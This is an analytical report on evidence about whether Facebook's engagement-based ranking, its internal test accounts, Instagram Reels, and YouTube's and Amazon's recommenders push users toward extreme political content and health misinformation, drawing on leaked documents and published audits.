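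The parties also had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone, and other events in their countries could also have affected it. Constella Intelligence, a security firm, found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The clashes might explain that rise even if the formula had no effect.

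According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, health misinformation and anti-vaccine content. Facebook still counted an angry reaction in a post's favour, whatever the user meant by it. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click it to signal dislike, but doing so led Facebook to show them more of the same.

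Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's framing misleads readers, because Facebook gave the extra weight to all five new reactions, not just anger. The totals support this. In 2020 users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points each, the angry reactions would have contributed about 2.1 billion points, less than 2% of the total for the three. They could still make a large difference to the scores of the posts that attracted most of them.

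In 2019, staff proposed lower weights for the angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions, but the company weighted all reactions equally until 2020. A planning note from July 2020 records a choice between weights of 0 and 0.5 for the angry reaction. Staff settled on zero after discussing with the communications department which figure would be easier to defend in public.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook changed what it rewarded and harmful content fell, which is close to the comparison needed to blame the objective for the harm. It is unclear how much of the fall came from the angry weight, because the company changed the weights for love and sad reactions and single-character comments in the same round. Merrill and Oremus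 also don't say how much harmful content fell. The feed still maximised engagement afterwards, so at least some of the harm came from a badly chosen weight that Facebook could drop without reducing activity.

Penalizing individual posts worked less well. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average score was in the hundreds, but a few posts reached a billion. If Facebook's systems judged one of these posts to be bad and halved its score, the remaining half a billion points would still put it at the top of the feed.

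### Removing the prediction of onward sharing

"Deep Reshares and Misinformation", an internal Facebook report from 2019, looked at posts that reach people through a share of a share. According to CMSWire, people were four times as likely to see misinformation in such a post as in a typical photo or link, and 20 times as likely in India.

The 2018 formula encouraged these chains through a component that staff called "downstream MSI". It raised a post in a person's feed if the model predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further down the chain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has a 2% chance of resharing a post, and that the reshare would draw ten comments worth 15 points each. Those comments would add an expected 0.02 × 10 × 15 = 3 points to the post's score, about six times the whole score of the housing story above. A post could therefore reach someone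 who hadn't asked for it, mainly because of how strangers were predicted to react to it later.

In early tests, reducing this component for health and civic posts (Facebook's term for politics and social issues) reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large the reduction was, but this is the most relevant result in the documents for health misinformation, because Facebook changed one part of the objective for a defined set of posts.

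Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, proposed going further than the earlier change for civic and health posts in countries at high risk of violence. For one month, 3% of users in most of those countries would get one of three changes, and another 1% would serve as a control group. The first change slowed posts that were spreading quickly through a chain of reshares. The second demoted reshares of reshares. The third removed the downstream prediction for all content, because the software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in these countries. The plan cited "proven effects on misinformation" from the earlier change. In the discussion below the plan, one employee wrote that demoting reshares of reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Another pointed out that the evidence linking such reshares to misinformation covered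 only the United States.

Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change worldwide. After a meeting in April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the proposal, wrote that he was open to testing it but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". So outside politics and health, a change that reduced false content could launch only if engagement stayed roughly the same.

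In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how the company later pushed news and civic content down more broadly. It notes a possible drawback, since earlier research found that exposure to news increases knowledge and reduces false beliefs. A feed with less political anger could therefore also leave people easier to mislead. These changes adjusted the ranking, whereas the 2020 chronological-feed experiment replaced it.

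### The company's reply

Facebook's public answer was mostly about society as a whole. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from autumn 2021, adds that polarisation had fallen in several countries with high social media use. The memo defends the 2018 change as based on research on well-being, but concedes that people became more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It also puts the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at about 0.05%.

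Much of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the staff's findings. A ranking change can fill feeds with angrier posts even if it is only a minor cause of a country's divisions. The hate speech figure also excludes posts that are false or infuriating but not hateful. The memo's stronger point is that misinformation also spreads on private messaging apps, which don't rank messages. People share false claims even without ranking, so the question is how much ranking adds to the spread.

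A spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", because Facebook had already counted likes, comments and shares. The 2017 feed also ranked posts by engagement, so comparing 2017 with 2018 means comparing two engagement formulas.

### Two accounts that Facebook ran on itself

Facebook's researchers also opened test accounts to see what the company recommended to new users. These tests were early versions of the audits that outside researchers now run.

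In summer 2019, a Facebook researcher created a test account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother from Wilmington, North Carolina. The account showed an interest in politics, parenting and Christianity and followed Fox News and Donald Trump, but had expressed no interest in conspiracy theories. Political Wire's *How Facebook Radicalizes Users* (2021), citing NBC News, reports that within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Fed Its Own Researchers QAnon Garbage* adds that within a week Facebook was also recommending groups about other conspiracy theories. The researchers described a "barrage of extreme, conspiratorial, and graphic content".

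Carol's interest in Trump and parenting was not a request for QAnon content. But two days is fast for drift. It seems more likely that Facebook's system had already linked similar pages to QAnon groups, because people who followed those pages also joined the groups, and used that link for Carol from the start. Group suggestions are also a separate product from News Feed, so they are weak evidence about how News Feed weighted comments and reactions. Facebook later stopped recommending civic and political groups, and told staff in a memo that the decision was permanent.

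The account in India ran for longer and had a stricter rule. *In India, Facebook Struggles to Combat Misinformation and Hate Speech* (Frenkel and Alba, 2021) reports that a researcher created the account on 4 February 2019, and that for three weeks it accepted every recommendation to join a group, watch a video or visit a page. BusinessWorld's *In just 21 days, Facebook led new user to gore, fake news* describes the user as a 21-year-old woman living in Jaipur, although Frenkel and Alba place the account in Kerala. The account followed only pages and groups that Facebook recommended or that it found through those recommendations.

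By the end, the feed was full of false reports and violent images. The Japan Times (2021) lists photographs of beheadings and doctored pictures of Indian air strikes on Pakistan. A group that promised "things that make you laugh" carried a false story that a bomb had killed 300 terrorists in Pakistan. Michigan Public (2021) reports that a feature called "Popular Across Facebook" displayed a napalm explosion from a video game, even though one of Facebook's fact-checking partners had already debunked it. The researcher wrote that they had seen more images of dead people in three weeks than in their entire life.

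Ten days after the account opened, a bombing at Pulwama in Kashmir killed more than 40 Indian soldiers, and India and Pakistan came close to war in the following weeks. Silverscreen India notes that the test coincided with the attack. Many Indian feeds must have become more violent that month, whatever their owners did. The test used a single account, so it had no control for this. A second account that followed only cooking pages over the same three weeks would have shown how much of the change came from the news and how much from the recommendations.

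The Indian account is also only one test. If just 5% of new accounts that behaved this way ended up with such a feed, a researcher who tried it once would still see the result one time in 20. The account is therefore some evidence that the outcome was not extremely rare, but it can hardly distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 90%. It is weaker evidence if staff ran other accounts with less striking results that nobody leaked. Its rule was also unrealistic, since few people accept everything a platform suggests, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that accepting recommendations blindly is what leads test accounts to extreme material. Still, the rule gave Facebook almost sole control over what the account followed, so it is hard to argue that this user had asked for pictures of beheadings.

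### Comments on Instagram Reels

Reels is the short-video feed that Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, added to Instagram in 2020 to compete with TikTok. In March 2026 Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told the BBC that the company had launched Reels without sufficient safeguards. The BBC also saw internal research on harmful content on Reels. According to the BBC's report, as republished by MyJoyOnline, bullying and harassment, hate speech, and violence or incitement were significantly more prevalent in comments on Reels than elsewhere on Instagram.

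The research covers comments on the videos, so it doesn't show that Instagram recommended more harmful videos or that anyone's feed became worse over time. Reels shows people a lot of videos by strangers, and people may be ruder to strangers than to friends.

In Arise News' *Meta, TikTok put engagement ahead of safety, exposing users to harmful content*, Motyl says that safety staff needed the Reels teams' approval to launch a protective feature, and that those teams had reason to refuse because "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic". An engineer at Meta told the BBC that senior managers had instructed him to allow more "borderline" content, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, because the share price was down. If the engineer is right, some of the harm in these feeds came from a decision to filter less, which would have had an effect whatever the ranking system was designed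 to maximize.

Meta denied intent, saying that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong", as quoted in Ground News' *TikTok and Meta risked safety to win algorithm arms race, whistleblowers say*. But angry reactions could push anti-vaccine posts up the feed without anyone at Facebook intending it, and the company kept rewarding those reactions for more than a year after its own data scientists had found the link.

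## YouTube's political recommendations: automated viewers and real viewers

Facebook's researchers tried one account at a time, but outside researchers have tested YouTube with as many as 100,000, often to check claims about its political recommendations. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led viewers to white supremacist rants, and that videos of Hillary Clinton led them to left-wing conspiracy theories.

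Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, point out that this worry combines two ideas: a "filter bubble", in which people keep getting the politics they already like, and a "rabbit hole", in which the videos also become more extreme over time. Only the rabbit hole involves drift, since a filter bubble gives people more of a subject they chose, though perhaps much more than they wanted.

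### Audits that click on whatever YouTube suggests

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 349 channels into four groups. The first was ordinary media. The second was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose circle of podcasters and academics who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. "Alt-lite" channels denied being white supremacist but entertained similar ideas, and "alt-right" channels openly promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers used the alt-right group to represent extreme content.

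They first traced people through 72 million comments. Of the people who had commented a little on alt-right channels in 2018, 23.3% had earlier commented only on alt-lite channels and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. The share who had earlier commented only on media channels never passed 6%. Most of these comments were probably friendly, since only 5 of the 900 that the team read criticised the video. So some people moved towards the extreme, but the comments don't show how they found the channels.

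To study the recommender itself, the team collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who picked among them at random for five steps. Related channels, which YouTube listed on each channel's page, led a viewer who started on an alt-lite channel to an alt-right one about 4% of the time, and a viewer who started on an Intellectual Dark Web channel about 1.5% of the time. Through recommended videos, the chance of getting from alt-lite to alt-right was about 0.05%. The test's design raised even that figure, because the simulated viewer could not follow recommendations to channels outside the study, which made up more than three-quarters of the video recommendations.

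The simulated viewer also had no viewing history, so the test left out personalisation. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) included it by giving 100,000 test accounts viewing histories. Each account watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five groups ranging from "very left" to "very right". The software then recorded the account's homepage and, starting from a randomly chosen video, followed the Up-Next recommendation up to 20 times.

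The team rated each video by the people who shared it on Twitter. If those people followed R well-known conservatives and L well-known liberals, the video's slant was:

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

A video whose sharers followed 30 conservatives and 10 liberals would score (30 − 10)/40 = +0.5. The formula measures a video's audience rather than its content, so a mild video that only conservatives shared would score as very right.

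The homepage looked like a filter bubble. Its first recommendation matched the account's own group 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones, which isn't surprising because the accounts had watched only videos from their own group.

The evidence for a rabbit hole was weaker. Along the Up-Next trail, the average slant of matching videos moved from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. Haroon and colleagues also report that very-right accounts got 37% more very-right videos at step 20, the end of the trail, than among the random starting videos. But the increase was already 70% at step 1, so the share was lower at step 20 than at step 1. This pattern looks more like ordinary personalisation than drift.

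The result closest to unrequested drift involved 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as problematic. None of the accounts had watched these channels in training. The channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined somewhat. Centrist accounts received 16,101 such recommendations, compared with 22,146 for very-right accounts, so an interest in right-wing politics explains only part of the exposure. However, the list is broad and includes channels labelled "Socialist", "ReligiousConservative" and "IDW" as well as QAnon and white identity channels.

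About 36% of accounts encountered at least one problematic channel. This share is much higher than 2.5% because a low rate per video adds up over many videos. If one video in 50 comes from a problematic channel, a viewer who watches 20 videos has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of seeing at least one such video.

An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), had a more alarming conclusion. It reported the same number of accounts and videos watched, so the data were probably the same. In that version, the average slant moved from +0.78 to +0.83 on the right and from −0.80 to −0.86 on the left, and the abstract described the recommendations as "increasingly radical". The published abstract says there was no meaningful increase in extremity. The later wording seems fairer, since even the larger shifts in the earlier version are small on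 a scale from −1 to +1.

*Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, concludes that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". This conclusion does not establish how many people follow those pathways.

### What real viewers watched

In 2021 Hosseinmardi and colleagues published a panel study that followed the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. According to the same group's later paper on counterfactual bots, panel studies of this kind found that viewing of radical videos did not rise on average over time or with session length, and that it correlated strongly with what the same people read elsewhere on the web.

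The preprint by Haroon and colleagues cites the 2021 study as finding that a significant percentage of users moved from moderate to extreme videos. Both descriptions of the study can be true, although they sound like opposites. If 2% of viewers start watching extreme videos in a year and another 2% stop, the average doesn't change.

The study also recorded how people reached extreme videos. According to Haroon and colleagues, 31.8% of extreme views began with a video recommendation and 8.5% on the homepage, which YouTube's recommender also fills. Recommendations therefore led to about 40% of extreme views. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) describes what appears to be the same study as showing that most viewers came from search results, the homepage or outside websites, and not by following chains of recommendations.

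That is a large share, but extreme channels may have depended on the recommender less than YouTube as a whole did. YouTube has said that recommendations account for more than 70% of all viewing time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts views and YouTube's counts time.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 915 people for a 2021 report to the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that monitors antisemitism and extremism. According to Haroon and colleagues, the report found that 9.2% of participants watched at least one video from an extreme channel, but under 1% of the recommendations that people followed led to such a video. Liu and colleagues summarise a 2023 article by Chen and colleagues as finding that watching extreme channels was relatively rare and was associated with hostile sexism, and that the viewers tended to subscribe to those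 channels.

Subscribing to a channel is a clear request, so later recommendations of its videos count as requested. However, Liu and colleagues note that the person could have first found the channel through a recommendation.

### YouTube's change in 2019

In 2019 YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce "borderline content", meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. It claimed that the changes cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot test this figure, because nobody can recreate YouTube as it was before the changes.

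The change makes it risky to treat the studies as one continuous series.

| Evidence | When researchers or software recorded it | Position relative to the change |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the 2019 audit | Mostly before 2019 | Before |
| Panel study of 300,000 people | 2016 to 2019 | Mostly before |
| Recommendations in the 2019 audit | May to July 2019 | During the year of the change |
| Chen and colleagues' browsing records | 2020 | After |
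| Haroon and colleagues' 100,000 accounts | By March 2022 | After |
| Counterfactual bots | Early 2023, using histories from October 2021 to December 2022 | After |

The evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that YouTube used to radicalise people and then stopped. The large panel study covers the old system and found no average rise in radical viewing, while the 100,000 automated accounts used the new system and still encountered more problematic channels as they went on. YouTube may well have improved in 2019, but studies of automated accounts and studies of real viewers would probably have disagreed even without that change.

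Tufekci's 2018 article is about YouTube's old recommendation system, so the bot experiments from the 2020s cannot show that she was wrong about it.

### Bots that copied a real person

Hosseinmardi and colleagues built their counterfactual bots to close the gap between the two kinds of study. They began with 4,583 panel members who had each watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and split their records into 24,871 histories of 120 videos. They chose 125 histories for the bots to copy, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people with far-right tastes. Far-right histories were rare, so the researchers heavily oversampled them.

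After all four bots had watched the same 60 videos, one continued with the videos the person had actually watched. Another always chose the top suggestion in the sidebar, a third chose at random from the sidebar's top 30, and the fourth chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

People chose more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied, whichever of the three rules the bot followed. The estimated gap in political score between the person's videos and the bot's was 0.047 for the homepage rule, 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion and 0.016 for a random sidebar video. These gaps are modest, since average scores in the researchers' main chart lie between about −0.24 and 0.24.

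These figures are also only starting values. Under the top-suggestion rule, each far-right video in the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap, and each centrist one subtracted about 0.001. For someone who had watched 20 of each, the gap is 0.029 + (20 × 0.003) − (20 × 0.001) = 0.069. The recommender therefore pulled hardest towards the middle for the people who had watched the most far-right material. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos. The calculation explains only 3 to 7% of the variation, so it predicts any one person's gap poorly.

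Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations play "if anything, a moderating role". Here, "moderating" is relative to what a person already watches. If half the videos a person watches are far-right and 40% of YouTube's suggestions to that person are too, a bot that follows the suggestions will watch less far-right material than the person did, so the recommender counts as moderating. Yet 40% could be many times what the same person would see on an unpersonalised homepage.

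The bots with centrist histories are more relevant to unrequested drift, because they had shown no preference for extreme videos. They ended up close to neutral after following YouTube's suggestions. This is good evidence that the recommender doesn't pull ordinary viewers to one political extreme, although it is based on only 32 histories.

These findings don't contradict the small rise in problematic channels that Haroon and colleagues found. If 2.5% of a bot's videos scored 0.2 and the rest scored zero, its average would be only 0.005. Far-left and far-right videos would also cancel out in an average. The main results leave out the 20% of videos that had no political score. Each video also took its channel's score, so an unusually extreme video from a mild channel would not have stood out.

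The researchers checked whether YouTube recommends too much far-right content after somebody watches several far-right videos in a row. Earlier panel work had found that such bursts predict more far-right viewing later. In this study, people who had watched two to four far-right videos among their last six generally went on to watch more partisan videos than bots that followed YouTube's recommendations. The bursts seem to reflect a change in what people wanted to watch, one that YouTube's recommendations were slow to match.

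### How quickly YouTube forgets

A second experiment simulated viewers who lose interest in extreme politics. Bots followed the watch histories of 44 far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 centrist videos, for both lengths of earlier history.

The homepage took longer to change than the sidebar. Its average score became neutral after roughly 30 videos, but a few far-right videos remained after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the decline. Someone who watches ten videos a day could therefore clear the sidebar in about three days and still find an occasional far-right video on the homepage more than a week later. Those videos count as unrequested because the person no longer watches far-right videos by then.

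These bots kept giving YouTube evidence of a new taste. A person who stops watching politics, or stops using YouTube for a month, gives it much less to learn from. The bots also did several months of viewing in two or three days. The researchers don't think the speed affected how YouTube responded, but they couldn't rule it out.

### Why a blind bot and a person end up in different places

If following the recommendations leads to extreme videos, it seems odd that so few people reach them. Horta Ribeiro, who led the 2019 audit, later worked with colleagues on a simulation of this "amplification paradox". They gave each simulated user a different utility for each item, meaning how much the user would value watching it.

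A bot and a person can watch different videos even when YouTube offers them the same ones. Suppose it offers ten videos each round, nine ordinary and one extreme. A bot that picks at random takes the extreme one 10% of the time, so over 20 rounds it has an 88% chance of watching at least one. If most people find the extreme video a twentieth as appealing as each of the others, they choose it with probability 0.05/(9 + 0.05), or about 0.6%, and their chance of watching at least one in 20 rounds is about 10%.

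In the simulation, users' lack of interest in niche items could also lead the recommender to show them less often. This is the feedback loop from the earlier toy example, working in the opposite direction.

The simulation resolves the paradox only if most people place a low value on extreme videos. The panel studies make that plausible for far-right politics. It is less obvious for a reassuring false claim about a disease, which a worried person might find very appealing. By the same arithmetic, the few people who like extreme material will often choose it. Someone who finds the extreme video 20 times as appealing as each of the others will pick it 20/29, or 69%, of the time.

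### Audits that disagree because of their settings

Some of the disagreement between audits comes from their methods rather than from the behavior of real viewers. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) changed one audit setting at a time and compared the results. Their test accounts first watched 32 videos on subjects such as flat-earth belief, either obscure ones from forums devoted to those subjects or popular ones. Each account then opened a starting video on an unrelated subject, obscure or popular, and followed recommendations for ten steps.

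The starting video often affected the recommendations more than the 32 training videos before it. Changing the starting video shifted the average popularity of the recommendations by 1.5 million or 2.9 million views, depending on what the account had watched in training. Changing the whole training set shifted it by 0.8 million or 1.8 million, so the ranges overlap. Haroon and colleagues used random starting videos and Hosseinmardi and colleagues used continuous histories, so they ran quite different tests, even though both sets of accounts had watched plenty of videos first.

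An audit's findings also depend on how many steps it follows. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, where they came from a narrower range of channels. A short audit will therefore tend to find that YouTube favours popular videos, while a longer one will find more obscure material. This general shift towards less popular videos might explain part of the rise from 1.2% to 2.5% in problematic channels.

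Researchers can't check every path through YouTube's recommendations. Each video has at least 40 recommendations beside it, so a full map of ten steps has at least 40¹⁰ paths, or about 10 quadrillion, and following each one requires a separate account. Chandio and colleagues followed five paths in each of 96 maps.

The study found no significant difference between accounts that watched 10% of a video and those that watched all of it, or between logged-in accounts and logged-out browsers that kept YouTube's cookies. This is mildly reassuring about the many audits that take such shortcuts. But each comparison used only eight maps, and the uncertainty was large. For one watch-time comparison, the plausible range ran from a fall of 3.5 million views to a rise of 1.5 million.

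Researchers on both sides cite the same audit, by Ledwich and Zaitsev. Chandio and colleagues cite it as evidence that YouTube steers viewers towards mainstream videos. In their preprint, Haroon and colleagues cite its finding that 16% of pathways led from moderate channels to extreme ones. Both citations are accurate if most routes lead to popular channels and a minority lead away from them.

### People whom the averages can hide

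Liu and colleagues tested how a slanted feed affects the people who watch it. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered four more, drawn from real YouTube recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the others, two took each side.

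The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points compared with the balanced version, about as much as if they had clicked at random. Among liberals, the liberal share rose by 6 points. So people don't reliably ignore recommendations, at least for fairly ordinary political videos, which limits how much reassurance the amplification paradox can offer.

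Viewers' attitudes hardly changed. In one experiment, conservatives who got slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative. Nearly all the other effects on attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero. The experiments could detect some persuasion, because the choice of first video shifted moderates' opinions slightly.

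Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a session of 15 to 30 minutes can't show what months of viewing would do, and that they could have missed a small group of very susceptible people. For example, if 2% of participants moved by half the length of the scale and nobody else moved, the average would shift by only 0.01. In the first experiment, the results for conservatives were compatible with an average shift of up to 0.04. Two percent of YouTube's over 250 million active users in the United States is more than five million people.

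Averaging is less of a problem in the counterfactual-bot study, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues sought out heavy far-right viewers and still found that the recommender offered them milder videos than they chose. But their design leaves out centrist viewers who are ready to be drawn in and pick the most extreme option each time. It covers people who already watch a lot of extreme videos and centrist viewers who accept whatever the recommender offers.

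A low rate of extreme recommendations could be enough for such a person. If 2.5% of suggestions come from problematic channels and a page lists 20 suggestions, there is a 40% chance that at least one comes from such a channel (assuming that the rate holds all the way down the page). The person would not have requested the first one, but by the fifth click YouTube could fairly say that they had shown an interest. Chen and colleagues, as quoted by Haroon and colleagues, found what amounts to a feedback loop, even if it starts with the viewer. Racially resentful people who watch extreme channels are "shown recommendations for more such videos when they do so".

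More recent work still gives some reason for concern about unrequested material. In 2026, Li and colleagues found a small rise in harmful content for accounts with a clean history, though their categories of harm did not include political extremism as such.

All of these audits tested YouTube's homepage, its related channels or the suggestions beside a video, where a person can see a title and decline to click. On Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, the next video starts without that choice. Liu and colleagues' fourth experiment came closer to this. Participants watched a sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and the increase had no detectable effect on their opinions. Unlike a real feed, though, the sequence could not respond to what they skipped or rewatched. In the amplification paradox, most viewers are protected because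 extreme videos have little appeal to them, but on Shorts they would have to see the start of such a video before rejecting it.

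## Vaccine and other health misinformation on YouTube and Amazon

Audits of health misinformation on YouTube and Amazon have found that viewing one anti-vaccine video or book often leads to recommendations for more. However, almost all of these audits began by searching for the subject or playing a chosen video about it. They mainly test whether the platforms keep recommending misinformation once someone has found it, and provide much less evidence about whether it reaches people who never looked for it.

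*Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, 2023) cites studies that classed 32% of YouTube videos about vaccines as negative in 2007 and 65.5% in 2017. A more recent study classed about 20% as anti-vaccine. The samples probably differed too much to show a trend, but a recommender that picked vaccine videos at random would have shown people many anti-vaccine ones.

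### Starting from a search or from an anti-vaccine video

In *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* (2021), Tang, Fujimoto and colleagues compared two ways of arriving at vaccine videos. They used no accounts, and in November 2019 their software requested recommendations through YouTube's data service for programmers, which ignores viewing history.

Two of the four networks began with searches, one using phrases such as "vaccine saves lives" and the other phrases such as "vaccine kills". The software took the first six results, then six recommendations for each, and continued for three levels. The other two networks began with anti-vaccine videos, to imitate someone who follows a link from another website. One started from 16 conspiracy videos and the other from 8 videos by supposed experts.

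| Starting point | Videos in the network | About vaccines | Anti-vaccine | Anti-vaccine share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine searches | 283 | 41 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Anti-vaccine searches | 354 | 40 | 5 | 1.4% |
| Conspiracy videos | 483 | 70 | 36 | 7.5% |
| Videos by anti-vaccine "experts" | 551 | 40 | 25 | 4.5% |

Even the hostile searches led mainly to reliable sources. Government agencies, universities and hospitals had posted about two-thirds of the vaccine videos in that network. A search for "vaccine kills" is arguably a request for anti-vaccine videos, but YouTube mostly did not provide them.

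The counts for the last two networks probably include their starting videos. Without those, the anti-vaccine shares would be about 4.3% and 3.1%, still two to four times as high as after a search.

The networks that began with anti-vaccine videos also contained misinformation about other health topics, in 110 videos in one network and 144 in the other, or about a quarter of each. The two search networks had four such videos in total. A person who opens a video about vaccines hasn't asked for false claims about cancer or diets, so these videos are closer to unrequested content than the vaccine misinformation is. Different people labelled the two pairs of networks, which might explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain most of it, since misinformation made up 1 to 2% of the videos on other health topics in the search networks and over 40% in the networks that began with anti-vaccine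 videos.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that pro-vaccine videos can lead viewers to anti-vaccine ones. In the networks that began with anti-vaccine videos, the odds that a pro-vaccine video was linked to an anti-vaccine one were roughly 9 to 12 times those for other videos. But the analysis ignored the direction of the links. If YouTube recommended a pro-vaccine video to viewers of an anti-vaccine one, the pro-vaccine video counted as "exposed", even if none of its own recommendations were anti-vaccine. That must have happened often in networks that started from anti-vaccine videos, so the result is weak evidence that pro-vaccine videos lead viewers to anti-vaccine ones.

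### How viewing builds a bubble, and what reverses it

That study used software with no history, so it couldn't show what happens to someone who keeps watching. Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing YouTube’s Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, tested this in March 2021 with accounts that watched 40 videos promoting a false belief and then 40 debunking it. The beliefs concerned vaccines, the 9/11 attacks, the moon landing, a flat earth and "chemtrails" (the idea that aircraft trails contain deliberately added poisons). They ran the test ten times for each topic. The accounts watched up to 30 minutes of each video and made five searches after every second video.

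The researchers recorded 17,405 different videos across the runs. They labelled 2,914 by hand and trained a model to label most of the rest, with 82% accuracy in tests. A video scored 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked misinformation, and 0 otherwise. A list's score is the average of its videos' scores, so ten recommendations with two promoting videos and one debunking video score 0.1. The table gives the scores for the top ten recommendations beside the video that was playing.

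| Topic | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

Only the increases for 9/11 and vaccines during the first 40 videos were statistically significant. The share of recommended videos that promoted misinformation rose from 2% to 13% for vaccines and from 14% to 43% for 9/11. The moon landing accounts watched 40 videos that called the landing a hoax, and their recommendations moved slightly towards debunking that claim.

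The researchers measured the starting 2% while the account was watching its first two anti-vaccine videos. It therefore reflects what YouTube showed beside an anti-vaccine video to a viewer with almost no history, not the feed of a person with no interest in the subject. Watching the other 38 or so videos raised the figure to 13%.

That increase was gradual. In preliminary tests, recommendations sometimes changed noticeably after 20 videos and sometimes only after 30 or more, so Srba and colleagues chose 40. For vaccines, most of the change came late in the sequence.

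The reversal was much faster. For most topics, the score fell sharply after the first debunking video, mainly because YouTube began to recommend more debunking videos. Promoting videos disappeared more slowly. By the end of the vaccine runs, they had fallen from 13% of recommendations to none, while debunking videos had risen from 9% to 37%.

Part of this sudden fall may come from the labelling. People labelled the recommendations at the start of the experiment and at the end of each phase, while the model labelled many of those in between. The scores dropped at about the point where labelling passed from people to the model. The model classed 56% of its recommended videos as debunking, while people classed 19% of theirs that way. But the homepage scores, which relied heavily on the model throughout, also dropped suddenly in most topics, so at least some of the change is probably real.

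YouTube's recommendations adjusted quickly to new viewing, as they did when Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched far-right accounts to a centrist's viewing history. But a real person in a misinformation bubble may not choose to watch even one debunking video.

Search results barely changed. The search score for vaccines was −0.60 at the start and −0.63 after 40 anti-vaccine videos. This result and the networks that Tang and colleagues built from searches suggest that YouTube protected its vaccine search results from misinformation better than it protected its recommendations.

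### Vaccine recommendations in 2019 and 2021

Srba and colleagues designed their audit to match Hussein and colleagues' mid-2019 audit of YouTube. They expected to find less misinformation, because YouTube had since announced improvements. Across all topics combined, the difference between the two audits was too small to distinguish from zero. Recommendations on the moon landing had improved, but those on vaccines had worsened.

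In 2019, among the top six recommendations to accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos, 1% of videos promoted misinformation and 29% debunked it. In 2021, 8% promoted it and 9% debunked it. The first recommendation changed most, with debunking videos falling from 77% to 19% and videos promoting misinformation rising from 1% to 11%.

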